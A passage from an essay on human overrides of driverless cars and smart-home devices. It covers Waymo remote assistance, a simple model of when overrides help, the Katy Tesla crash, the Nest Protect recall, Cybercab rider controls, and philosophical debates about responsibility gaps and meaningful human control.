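One way to do this is to have two workers independently confirm that the signals are off before the car moves. If each wrongly answers "No" once in 50 times (another invented number), both would be wrong once in 2,500. The real improvement would be smaller, because both would be watching the same video and might make the same mistake.

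Double-checking every request would also lengthen delays during a blackout. The 20 workers who clear 40 requests a minute would clear only 20 a minute if each request needed two answers. Waymo could reserve the second check for a few dangerous questions, such as those about school buses, and let cars decide more of the routine questions themselves.

### The case for remote assistance

Remotely assisting a driverless car is a much easier job than supervising a Level 2 car. Waymo's remote workers receive specific questions, often about a car that has already stopped, and nobody expects them to prevent a collision. This arrangement avoids most of the vigilance problem Bainbridge described.

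The newsletter Changing Lanes compares remote assistance to phoning a friend on a quiz show: the contestant gets more information from someone trustworthy but still has to choose the answer. Without this help, a car facing a strange arrangement of cones would have to guess, which could put it among road workers, or stay where it was, which could block the street.

The road record partly supports this defence. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes already includes the effects of any bad advice from its remote workers, which suggests that remote assistance isn't causing large numbers of injuries. The rate doesn't show how many crashes the workers prevent, or how the cars would perform without them.

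In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and spent several days at one of its sites. It confirmed that Waymo followed industry best practice and that its workers were assisting the cars, not driving them remotely. The audit is useful evidence about training and procedures, but it doesn't measure how often workers give the right answer or how the system copes with a surge.

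Motional's experience suggests that improvements to driverless cars can reduce their need for remote help with particular problems. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles. By March 2026, the share was about 6%, which Motional attributes to better lane changing and obstacle avoidance. These figures are shares, so they don't show whether the total number of remote interactions fell.

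Remote workers, however skilled, can help only after a car requests it. During the faulty software release that led to Waymo's school-bus recall, cars calculated that driving past a bus was correct, so they may have registered no uncertainty to report. Waymo's remote workers do not monitor cars between requests, so they may never learn of a failure that a car does not report.

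## The case for a human override

The main safety reason for giving people an override is that a person in the car or the house may notice a failure that the software has not reported. But people also overrule software that is right, and an override usually does not prevent them from making that mistake.

### Four kinds of override

People can stop a system, take control from it, veto one of its actions, or bypass it physically.

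| Kind | In a car | In a home | What the person has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system | A rider tells a driverless taxi to pull over | A resident switches off an automation | That something is wrong |
| Taking control | A driver steers or brakes | A resident sets the heating by hand | What to do instead |
| Vetoing one action | A driver cancels a lane change | A resident silences an alarm | That this action is wrong |
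| Bypassing it physically | A passenger pulls a mechanical door release | A resident opens a smart lock with a key | Where the release is and how it works |

Of the ways to override a system, stopping it takes the least skill and taking control takes the most. A rider who sees floodwater ahead can stop the car without knowing another route, but a person who takes control has to do the system's job, perhaps at 70 mph. A physical bypass doesn't go through the software, so it can work when the software has crashed or the power is out.

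### The safety argument

The argument that an override makes people safer has four premises:

1. The system sometimes makes an error that it does not detect.
2. A person can notice the error.
3. That person has the time and the means to act.
4. Corrections prevent more harm than mistaken interventions cause.

There is plenty of evidence for the first premise, that automated systems make mistakes, including the Waymo cars that drove past school buses. The second, that a person can spot the mistake, is true of only some errors. Anyone at the kerb can see a bus's flashing lights, but a resident can't tell that a plug's "online" status is false without checking the plug. The third, that the person can intervene in time, is often false in cars, where drivers may need several seconds to take over. It is usually true of heating if somebody is at home.

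The fourth premise is easy to overlook, and it can fail even when the other three hold. In Austin, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus, then drove past it because a remote worker gave the car a wrong answer.

### When corrections outweigh mistakes

Suppose a system makes a wrong decision with probability *e*. When it is wrong, the person corrects it with probability *c*. When it is right, the person wrongly overrules it with probability *w*. If a correction prevents as much harm as a mistaken override causes, the override helps when:

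e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose a system is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and a person catches half its errors. In a million decisions, the system makes 1,000 errors and the person corrects 500 of them. To do more good than harm, the person must wrongly overrule fewer than 500 of the 999,000 correct decisions, so *w*, the share of correct decisions they overrule, must be below about 1 in 2,000.

That is a demanding standard. Even someone who wrongly overrides only one in 500 correct decisions would add about 2,000 errors while removing 500. The standard also rises as the software improves, so a person who makes one version safer could make the next more dangerous. If the system is wrong only once in 10,000 decisions, *w* must be below about 1 in 20,000.

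When the harms are equal, the inequality requires more than half of all overrides to be right. A company could check this by judging whether each override in a sample was right, though it would often have to guess what the system would have done without the override.

Harms are seldom equal. Let *B* be the harm that a correction prevents and *M* the harm that a mistaken override causes. The condition becomes:

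e × c × B > (1 − e) × w × M

The table uses the same system and person as before, with *e* at 1 in 1,000 and *c* at one half.

| Harm prevented compared with harm caused (B/M) | *w* must be below about | Share of overrides that must be right |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1 in 20,000 | 91% |
| Equal | 1 in 2,000 | 50% |
| 100 times | 1 in 20 | 1% |

Asking a taxi to pull over on a quiet street is near the bottom of the table, much lower than grabbing the wheel on a highway. A rider who asks to pull over loses a few minutes if she is wrong and may prevent an injury if she is right, so the pull-over button is worth having even if she is wrong 98 times out of 100.

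*c* has to be estimated from cases where the system is wrong, and these may be hard for people too. Darkness and low sun impair both human vision and cameras. A driver who spots 99% of hazards on ordinary roads may spot a much smaller share of those the software misses.

### The Katy crash

In the fatal crash at a house in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, the driver's override appears to have caused the harm. He had FSD (Supervised) engaged on Rose Hollow Lane, a residential street with a 30 mph limit that ends at an intersection where drivers must turn right. Preliminary NTSB findings released on July 15 support Tesla's account that he overrode the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Security footage shows the car going straight through the intersection, and it hit the house at more than 70 mph. It was daylight, and the road was dry.

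Nobody has established why the driver pressed the pedal. Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) describes an arrest affidavit in which he said he was making a food delivery, changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out". He denied having felt ill. According to the affidavit, he had no alcohol or common street drugs in his system and had not used the brake in the minute before the crash. ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) cites court documents that place the override only seconds before impact.

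The driver may have pressed the accelerator on purpose, by mistaking it for the brake, or by slumping onto it while unconscious. He did not brake, which is consistent with all three explanations. Police arrested him for manslaughter on July 1, and he had not entered a plea by mid-July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

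In *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, Condon (2026) takes the findings to suggest that the self-driving software was not to blame. That is a fair reading about the speed. But if the driver had stopped responding, the findings leave open whether the car should have detected it. They also leave open whether pressing the pedal fully should let a car go more than twice the speed limit on a street that is about to end.

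If the findings hold, Katy counts as a mistaken override with a very large *M*. This is true even if the driver was unconscious, because *w* has to include slips, falls and pressing the wrong pedal as well as bad judgements.

One crash can't show that *w* is high, though. A driver whose Tesla stops needlessly on an interstate can press the same pedal to get moving before a truck hits it. That override may save a life, but nobody investigates it because there was no crash. Crash records therefore leave out most of the overrides that went right.

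The pedal's effect could vary with the situation. Hard acceleration from a standstill on an interstate is often sensible, while accelerating to 70 mph on a residential street almost never is. The car could have limited the driver to 40 mph unless he released the pedal and pressed it again. He could still have steered, braked and driven faster than the law allows, but a crash at 40 mph has 70% less energy than one at 73 mph. A limit like this requires reliable information about the road, because it would be dangerous if the map wrongly listed a highway as a residential street.

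### A smoke alarm that people could silence by accident

Nest Labs began selling the Nest Protect, a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm, in November 2013. Its Nest Wave feature let owners temporarily silence some alerts by waving an arm vigorously near the alarm. This saved them from standing on a chair to pull out the battery when burnt toast set it off, as Green Building Advisor's *Nest Alarm Back on the Market* explains. But other movements could also activate the feature.

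Nest Labs halted sales on April 3, 2014, and remotely switched off the feature on internet-connected alarms. On May 21, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of about 440,000 alarms. According to CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014), activity near an alarm during a fire could keep it from sounding right away. Nest Labs had received no reports of injuries or damage.

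The value of a human veto depends on how much harm its mistakes do, as well as how often it is right. Silencing a smoke alarm is one such veto. Suppose that 99 alarms in 100 come from cooking, and that people silence 90% of those but also accidentally silence 5% of real ones. In 10,000 alarms, they would correctly silence 8,910 and wrongly silence 5. But if a delayed fire alarm is 10,000 times as bad as a few minutes of noise, those 5 mistakes do more than five times as much harm as the correct vetoes prevent.

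The worst feature of this design is that the alarm was most likely to receive an accidental veto during a fire, when a veto was most dangerous. People in a burning kitchen move about quickly and may wave at the smoke. A single value of *w* also does not show this, and a test with people sitting quietly in a room would have missed it.

Removing the gesture also has a drawback, because some owners will go back to pulling out the battery when toast sets off the alarm. If they forget to put it back, the alarm won't sound in a real fire. A button that somebody has to press on purpose, and that silences the alarm for only a few minutes, seems better than either the gesture or pulling out the battery.

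The recall also shows a weakness of remote repairs. Nest Labs had shipped the alarms with the gesture switched on, and alarms that owners had never connected to the internet did not receive the update. CPSC told those owners to connect their alarms immediately.

### Who decides that a thermostat is wrong?

Experiments with smart thermostats provide evidence of what people do with an easy override. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) analysed two field experiments with 1,385 volunteer households in California. Households were randomly assigned either to be offered a free Honeywell smart thermostat with professional installation or to keep their old thermostat. About 73% of those offered one ended up with a working device. The researchers tracked energy use in both groups over 18 months.

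Engineering models had predicted savings of 1.3% on electricity and 4.0% on gas. In the experiments, households with the new thermostats used 0.09% less electricity and 1.70% more gas, and neither difference was statistically significant. The gas result is precise enough to rule out the predicted saving, but the electricity result has a margin of error of almost 4% either way, so a saving of 1.3% remains possible.

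Brandon and colleagues examined nearly four million events recorded by thermostats in 372 homes, most of them in Northern California. People had programmed schedules roughly in line with official advice to cool to 78°F and heat to 68°F. But they overrode those schedules an average of 1.7 times a day, mostly to make the house warmer in winter or cooler in summer.

The households that programmed the most settings used 19% less gas than the comparison group. Gas use was about 32% higher in the tenth of households that most often overrode their schedules. These figures don't show that overriding caused the difference, because families who adjust their heating all day may also have draughty houses or a baby at home.

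Whether these overrides were mistakes depends on the goal. If the goal was to save energy, most of them were, and there were enough to cancel the benefit. But many of the same overrides were corrections if the goal was to keep the people in the house comfortable. A schedule written in October did not allow for someone coming home early with a cold in December. Brandon and colleagues think a wish for comfort explains much of the behaviour.

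The inequality can't settle this because it compares errors with corrections, and somebody must first decide what counts as an error. In the Katy crash, the error was obvious because the car ended up in a living room. In a smart home, the resident usually sets the standard and can change it.

### Overruling a device in one's own life

Another argument for overrides is based on autonomy, people's authority to run their own lives. A woman who sets her bedroom to 65°F on a July night may sleep badly and regret the bill. Her thermostat could show her the cost before she confirms, but it should not be able to block the setting, because the bedroom and the money are hers and she bought the thermostat to serve her purposes.

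The autonomy argument doesn't depend on *e*, *c* or *w*. Unlike the safety argument, it doesn't get weaker as software improves and fewer errors remain to correct. Even if a thermostat always chose better temperatures than its owner, she would still have a reason to keep the final say, just as an adult may ignore a doctor who is right.

One objection is that people sometimes defeat their own aims. The Californians had chosen their schedules themselves, apparently to save energy, and then undid them a little at a time. A person may want help sticking to a plan. That is a good reason for a manufacturer to offer a setting that makes overriding slower, provided she can turn it off, but not to impose one.

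John Stuart Mill's classic limit on this kind of freedom, from *On Liberty* (1859), is that society may use force against a competent adult to prevent harm to others, but not merely for that adult's own good. A driver in Katy can't appeal to autonomy to justify doing 70 mph past other people's houses. If he was unconscious, there was no choice to respect.

The limit also applies inside the home. A father who turns off the heating in January makes that decision for his baby too. Somebody who silences a smoke alarm in a block of flats also puts the neighbours at risk. In a shared house, several people may have an equal claim to the thermostat, and an abusive partner can use an override to control the others. The autonomy argument supports each person's control over what mainly affects that person, and having the password doesn't entitle anyone to more.

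The same reasoning can support letting a utility limit thermostat settings in a grid emergency, because thousands of refusals might contribute to a blackout even though one makes almost no difference.

### Cars without manual controls

The Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so even a rider who clearly sees a danger can't override the car by taking over the driving.

Giving passengers in a self-driving taxi a steering wheel could make the ride less safe. A passenger is usually looking at a phone or out of the side window, so she would rarely correct an error by steering. Drunk or frightened passengers and bored teenagers would also be able to use the wheel. Suppose the software makes a serious error in 1 of 10,000 decisions, and the passenger would catch 1% of those errors. If a wrong intervention does as much harm as an uncaught error, the wheel would make the ride safer only if passengers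 wrongly used it in fewer than about one in a million correct decisions.

The calculation depends on the software being good, but the Cybercab's record is still very short. Tesla put only dozens of the cars on the road at the launch, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026). Waymo's low crash rates come from different cars and different software, so they don't show how safe the Cybercab is.

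NHTSA's inquiry into the Cybercab concerns its certification, which carmakers in the United States carry out themselves. According to Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026), in one of its questions to Tesla the agency quotes an existing rule that the "service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control" and asks how a car with no brake pedal complies.

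The agency also asks whether a human can drive the car with temporarily attached controls, and whether Tesla relied on such controls when it certified the car. If Tesla did, it has to explain how it could then remove them, since federal law prohibits making required safety equipment inoperative. The order does not establish that Tesla did this. The agency asks which standards Tesla decided did not apply to the car, and requests any evidence that the car fails a standard that does apply.

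Another legal route is an exemption. NHTSA reviewed the robotaxis of Zoox, an Amazon company, after Zoox had certified them itself. In 2025, NHTSA closed that review and gave Zoox a temporary exemption, according to ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles with no brakes* (2026). The agency has asked Tesla how the Cybercab complies without an exemption.

NHTSA's decision about the brake pedal won't show whether passengers would be safer with one, because the rule is based on the assumption that someone in the car is driving. A car could be safe without meeting the rule, and one that meets it could have a pedal that no passenger would press in time. NHTSA says it is updating its standards for automated vehicles, but the existing ones apply until it finishes.

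### What a passenger can still do

Cybercab riders can still stop the car. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describes several controls with different effects.

| Rider's action | Effect during a ride |
|---|---|
| Touches "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app | The car stops at the side of the road as soon as it safely can |
| Presses the STOP button between the ceiling lights | The car pulls over in the same way, and the rider is put through to Tesla's support staff |
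| Pulls the door lever lightly | The ride continues |
| Pulls the door lever all the way up | The door releases mechanically, and the car ends the trip and stops in its lane; at high speed it may pull over instead |

For most of these effects, the effort required suits the risk. Asking the car to pull over is easy, and a mistaken request does little harm. Stopping in a lane is more dangerous, as the deaths of two Tesla drivers in stopped cars in Florida and Arizona suggest. It therefore takes a firm pull, so a sleeve that catches the lever lightly won't stop the car.

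These controls also serve the rider's autonomy. She may want to get out because she feels sick or has changed her mind, and she shouldn't have to persuade anyone that the car has made an error. But her right to leave doesn't include making the car stop in front of a truck. Pulling over at the next safe place respects both her wishes and other people's safety.

A pull-over request depends on the same software that is driving the car, which is an important weakness. If the car has misjudged the water on a flooded street and is about to drive in, it may also misjudge where to stop. On a highway, pulling over may take some time, and no control in the cabin lets a rider brake immediately at 65 mph. Tesla tells riders to use the door lever if they are in imminent danger or the car doesn't stop when they ask, but at highway speed even that may only lead to another attempt to pull over.

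People outside the car, particularly firefighters, may also need an override. They can't climb into a stalled Cybercab and drive it away. They may have to push it and turn its front wheels by hand, according to Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla’s Cybercabs*.

Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) tells first responders to first phone Tesla and ask it to immobilise the car. They should then "cage" the car, by putting obstacles on all sides where its cameras can see them, and block its wheels. Opening a door or unfastening a passenger's seat belt should also make it park. If they can't reach Tesla, they should cage the car before touching it. That advice could matter, since callers overloaded Waymo's emergency line during the San Francisco blackout. But caging only works if the car detects the obstacles, while blocking a wheel works even if every camera has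 failed.

### Door releases and keys

A car door that opens at the push of a button needs another way to open when the power fails, perhaps after a crash or during a fire. In the Cybercab, lifting a lever gently opens the door electrically when the car is parked, and lifting the same lever fully releases the door mechanically.

A single lever is a good choice because a trapped passenger doesn't have to find a hidden cable. If pulling the lever does nothing, she will probably pull harder, which is the correct procedure. With the Nest alarm, by contrast, a frightened person's natural movements could trigger the wrong result.

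The release has limits, though. Without power, the doors are heavy and don't stay open, and a fully closed window may shatter. Tesla warns emergency crews that the release may not work properly if a crash has damaged the doors, so they may have to cut people out.

Safe Ride News' *Mechanical Alternatives to Electronic Door Buttons* (2026) advises people to learn about mechanical door releases before an emergency, and to check the owner's manual to see whether they should practise using them. A family can do that with its own car, but a taxi passenger may be in that model for the first time. Tesla also tells riders not to use the mechanical release unless there is an emergency or the power is out, because it can damage the window and trim, so most people who ever need it will be using it for the first time.

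Keys and switches do the same job at home. They are mainly useful because they don't share the software's faults. Suppose a lock's app fails once in 1,000 attempts, and its owner has forgotten her key once in 100. If the two failures are independent, she is locked out once in 100,000 attempts. A backup button in the same app would add almost nothing, because a server outage would disable it too. But because the key works without the app, removing a former partner from the app won't keep him out if he has kept a copy of the key.

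### Making the safer override easier

How much effort an override takes should depend on the harm that could come from using it wrongly and the harm that could come from using it too late. A pull-over button should take one touch. Full acceleration on a residential street could take two deliberate actions, because a mistake can kill someone and the delay will rarely matter.

Another approach is to let people override the system but limit how long the override lasts, so they can correct a mistake before it does much damage. If a Cybercab detects something in the way of its door, it won't open the door automatically. A rider who can see that the path is clear can hold down an icon to open it anyway, and the door stops moving when she lets go. An alarm that comes back on a few minutes after being silenced works the same way.

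Some overrides are both urgent and dangerous. A passenger in a burning car needs to get out immediately, but a passenger who opens the door of a moving car may die. A stiffer manual door release would make accidental opening less likely, but it would also trap passengers who need to escape. Locking the release based on the car's speed is better, but a lock that depends on a speed sensor could fail in a fire. Tesla leaves the manual release available and warns riders to wait for the car to stop unless the danger is immediate. This favours trapped passengers but leaves some risk that a confused passenger will open the door while the car is moving.

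A smart home has no single safe fallback like a car pulling over. Switching off a faulty heater is usually safe in May, but in January it could let the pipes freeze or endanger a baby. Stopping all automation might leave a door locked or cut the power to a breathing machine. An "off" button for a whole house therefore needs a safe state for each device. For example, heating could fall back to a simple thermostat set at 16°C, and the front door could always be opened by hand from the inside.

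## The accountability gap

When someone can override an automated system, people can blame that person if it fails. If a car has a brake pedal, people can say after a crash that the driver should have pressed it, even if she had only half a second. If the car has no pedals, or a home agent made the decision while the household slept, it may be hard to say who is to blame.

An accountability gap arises when an automated decision causes harm and either no one can fairly be held accountable or no one is in practice. In the first case, a true gap, everyone involved has a good excuse. In the second, someone does deserve blame, but others can't find out who or are reluctant to say.

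### Four meanings of "responsible"

A woman is driving at a safe speed when a child runs out from behind parked cars. She can't stop in time, and her car breaks the child's leg. She caused the injury but isn't to blame, because she did nothing wrong. She still owes the parents an explanation of what happened, and she or her insurer may owe them compensation. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, calls the duty to compensate moral liability and distinguishes it from blame.

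These four things can be separated in other ways too. A driver who speeds down the same street and hits nobody deserves some blame but owes no compensation. A company's chief executive may owe the public an explanation for a fault that an engineer introduced before she joined. So a fund that promptly pays every victim of a driverless car would settle who compensates them but not whether anyone was to blame.

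### Matthias's argument

The best-known argument for a true gap is Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). It begins with ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who uses it accepts responsibility for the results. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible, because nobody who lights a candle expects it to explode.

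Matthias thinks that machines which learn while in use upset this arrangement. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. A person is to blame for what a machine does only if she could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it runs, so neither its maker nor its user can foresee or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. The machine can't take the blame itself.
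4. So for some of the harm these machines do, nobody is to blame.

One of his examples is an elevator system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but not what the elevators will do on a given morning. The system learns by trial and error, so it must make some errors, and no programmer can remove them all beforehand.

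Matthias accepts that blameless accidents are not new. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. He worries that such cases are becoming more common because people increasingly depend on learning machines.

Few people dispute the third step, which Matthias mostly takes for granted. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* gives a good reason to accept it: holding someone responsible makes sense only if they can hear the demand, understand it and respond.

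His argument fits a learning thermostat better than a Waymo car. The thermostat closely resembles his elevator because it builds its schedule in the customer's home. Waymo's school-bus fault came from a software release that engineers had written, not from behavior the cars had learned on the road.

### Does blame require control and foresight?

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, disputes the first step with the case of someone who chooses to use a dangerous machine that acts at random. She can't predict or control what it will do, but if it hurts somebody, she is plainly responsible for having switched it on. *Find the Gap* (2024) adds that people often lack full knowledge and control in everyday life and still hold each other responsible.

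Matthias partly answers this by granting that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling such elevators without proper warning of the dangers, but he treats this as separate from blame for a specific thing an elevator did. The distinction is real, but it makes his conclusion weaker than it sounds. A victim's family mostly wants to know whether somebody should have prevented the death, and releasing a machine that nobody can predict is one way of failing to prevent it. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) concludes that there are no gaps, because each harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators.

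### Do makers and users lack both?

Königs imagines an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to identify the risks. It injures bystanders. She couldn't have predicted that particular accident, but she is to blame because she was careless. She would also be to blame if she knew the risk was high and took it anyway, or if she wanted the vehicle to hurt people.

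Defenders of the gap therefore need to describe conduct that would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but is blameless with an autonomous one. Carelessness and malice don't qualify because they are blameworthy with either, and people who take proper care would usually be blameless with an ordinary machine too. Königs doesn't rule out that such conduct exists, but says nobody has specified it.

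Champagne replies in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025) that nobody can "foresee and limit" what a truly autonomous machine does, any more than parents can with an adult child. But he also says that the gap arises only when a machine has a strict autonomy resembling free will, and that nobody has yet built robots that can make their own decisions. If he is right, his defence of Matthias doesn't apply to any car or thermostat now on sale.

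Nyholm objects that automated cars don't act independently of people. He compares the car to a child who robs a bank with an adult. The child may hold the gun and do most of the work, but the adult planned and supervises the robbery, so the adult is responsible. A car likewise pursues goals that people set, under their supervision, so we should ask which of those people are most responsible. He suggests five questions for identifying them. The table applies these questions to two kinds of car.

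| Question | BlueCruise (partial automation) | Waymo (driverless) |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises the car? | The driver | Waymo |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | The driver | Waymo; a rider can ask it to pull over |
| Whose preferences shape how it drives? | Mostly Ford's; the driver sets the speed | Waymo's |
| Who is best placed to observe it on the road? | The driver | Waymo, through the car's sensors |
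| Who understands how it works? | Ford; the driver in outline | Waymo |

In *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, De Jong (2019) objects that the answers can point to different people who aren't working together. If a car crashes on the way to the grocery store, one person may have chosen the store and another may have written the software that chose the route. De Jong also doubts that small portions of blame spread over many people will add up to what the harm seems to call for.

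The objection has more force for BlueCruise than for Waymo. Waymo is the answer to nearly every question about who is responsible for its driverless car, although it may still be hard to say which of its employees was at fault. A BlueCruise driver supervises a system whose behaviour Ford largely determined, so the problem Matthias raised about machines that leave people out is most awkward when a person is still at the wheel.

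Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, unexpectedly support Matthias on passengers in fully autonomous cars. They think the state may require users to watch the road and intervene only as long as users have a real chance of preventing accidents. They cite German figures of about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres, and doubt that anyone could stay alert for accidents even rarer than that. They argue that publicly blaming a person for a death she had no real chance to prevent is a form of defamation.

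They still argue that all users should share the cost of crashes, through a tax or compulsory insurance, because everyone who uses such a car exposes others to a similar risk and the person whose car crashes is merely unlucky. If 100,000 owners' cars caused 20 crashes a year at $500,000 each (invented figures), every owner would pay $100 a year. Nyholm points out that this might not satisfy people who want somebody punished, a mismatch that the philosopher John Danaher calls a retribution gap.

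### If nobody is to blame, is anything missing?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that the gap exists. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) summarises part of his case as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a human, we can hold that human responsible. If we can't, and the machine isn't a proper target of blame either, then nobody deserves blame and it is a mistake to demand it.

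Königs also thinks we needn't worry much about responsibility gaps, even if they exist. Champagne finds this incoherent, arguing that a responsibility gap, like a calamity, is bad by definition. But a definition can't settle whether a death that is no one's fault is worse than any other accident. When lightning kills a walker, the death is terrible, but nobody thinks someone should be to blame for it.

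Practical reasons for concern are more convincing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that if designers and operators can regularly escape blame, they will have less reason to be careful, and victims may be less likely to receive compensation. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller had earlier pointed out that bridges sometimes collapse with nobody at fault, and that society accepts this if the engineers took all reasonable precautions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable precautions are for a bridge, but that there is no such agreement for AI.

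This reply seems right, and it shifts the problem to deciding what care a maker owed. Tigard's dilemma works once we know that. Until then, a company can call almost any failure unforeseeable, and outsiders have no agreed standard for challenging the claim.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias described only one of four gaps, and that machine learning isn't necessary for any of them. In large bureaucracies, many people have long contributed a little to harms for which no individual seems to be at fault. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. An automated car adds more contributors, such as the carmaker, its software suppliers, other drivers whose data trained the system, and the agencies that set standards and license drivers.

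| Gap | What is missing | Example from cars or homes |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to each other | An installer who can't tell a family why their home agent turned off the heating |
| Public accountability | Public officials' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A regulator that approves a car on the basis of confidential data |
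| Active responsibility | Awareness of one's duty to prevent harm, or the ability and will to fulfil it | A designer of doorbell cameras who has never considered abusive partners |

The first three kinds of responsibility concern something that has already happened, while active responsibility concerns what people should do beforehand. An engineer may lack it because she believes that misuse of her product is someone else's responsibility, or because she knows it is hers but does not have the training or courage to resist a deadline.

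The list is useful because closing one gap can leave the others open. Waymo could pay for every injury its cars caused and still keep the reasons secret. Another company might explain a crash fully and show that nobody was at fault.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared some human operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame despite having had little control over the system, and this protects the system's reputation.

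One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. Operators took this to mean the valve was closed. Many people blamed the accident on operator error, although the panel's designers had helped cause the mistake.

Blame can be misplaced without there being an accountability gap. Someone may receive blame she doesn't deserve, or far more than her share, and often somebody else deserves it instead. If investigators completely clear an operator who had been blamed, then find that a designer ignored a known danger, there was never a gap, because the designer was to blame all along.

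The two can also occur together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, following Danaher, warn that people who can't find a culprit may look for a scapegoat, and the operator is usually the easiest person to find. If investigators stop at the operator, they won't learn whether anyone else was at fault.

### Whom people blame

Edmond Awad and colleagues studied this in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control. The primary driver steered, and the secondary driver could intervene. Either could be a human or a machine.

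In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver steered into the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver had made a mistake. Participants put more blame on that driver, whether it was a human or a machine. In other stories, the primary driver headed for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to step in. Both had made a mistake, and when one was a human and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less.

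The second kind of story closely resembles the fatal BlueCruise crashes. Awad and colleagues warned that the public may underreact to faulty software in cars with shared control, because human error draws attention away from the software's faults.

Two later studies extend the result but don't strictly replicate it, because they used different designs. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Niek Beckers and colleagues asked whether people make allowance for how automation affects a driver. Participants recognised that the driver had become less able to avoid the crash, but they still blamed her most. Ignorance of the driver's difficulty can't explain that blame, so the study is good evidence of a moral crumple zone in public opinion.

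*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared automated vehicles with human drivers who made mistakes in the same situations, and found that people blamed the automated vehicles more. The findings are compatible, because a car that drives alone has no human driver to take the blame. However, all three studies asked for opinions on imaginary crashes, and people who have heard days of evidence about a real one may judge differently.

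### Meaningful human control

One proposal for preventing both missing and misplaced blame is meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a philosophical account of it with two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, including people other than the user, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A car that passes a loading school bus may serve its passenger's wish to arrive on time, but it does not respond to lawmakers' reason for requiring drivers to stop, which is that children may be crossing.

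Tracing requires a link between what the system does and at least one person involved in designing or operating it. That person must understand what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Naming someone in a contract isn't enough. If a company appoints a safety manager who can't follow the engineers' reports, tracing fails.

A driverless taxi could meet both conditions with nobody at the wheel, if it responded to the right reasons and competent people at the company answered for it. A driver in a partially automated car might keep her hands on the wheel for the whole trip and still lack meaningful control, because she doesn't know that the car won't respond to a stopped vehicle.

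The conditions are more useful for identifying bad arrangements than for settling hard cases, because people's reasons conflict. Tracking alone doesn't determine whether a thermostat should follow a cold resident or a utility short of electricity.

### Does feeling responsible mean being in control?

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tried to measure some of this in a driving simulator. They recruited 24 people aged 23 to 36, mostly students and researchers in Delft. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and drove repeatedly along 1.4 km of rural road, overtaking slower vehicles with oncoming traffic in the other lane. The car held 50 km/h, and participants could only steer.

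Each person drove one trial by hand, then eight with automation, four in each of two modes. In shared control, the driver and the software applied force to the steering wheel at the same time. In traded control, the driver took full control by pushing the wheel firmly enough, and the software gradually took over again once she had stopped pushing for one second.

Every automated trial contained a silent failure, in which the software steered towards a motorcyclist and would hit him unless the driver intervened. George and colleagues had told participants that the system might make such errors and that they needed to step in when it did. After each trial, participants rated statements from 1 to 10, including one about whether they had felt responsible for the driving.

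Drivers responded sooner under shared control and kept a larger margin from the motorcyclist. The researchers detected responses differently in the two modes, which may explain some of the difference in response time. But ratings of responsibility were fairly high in both modes and did not differ significantly.

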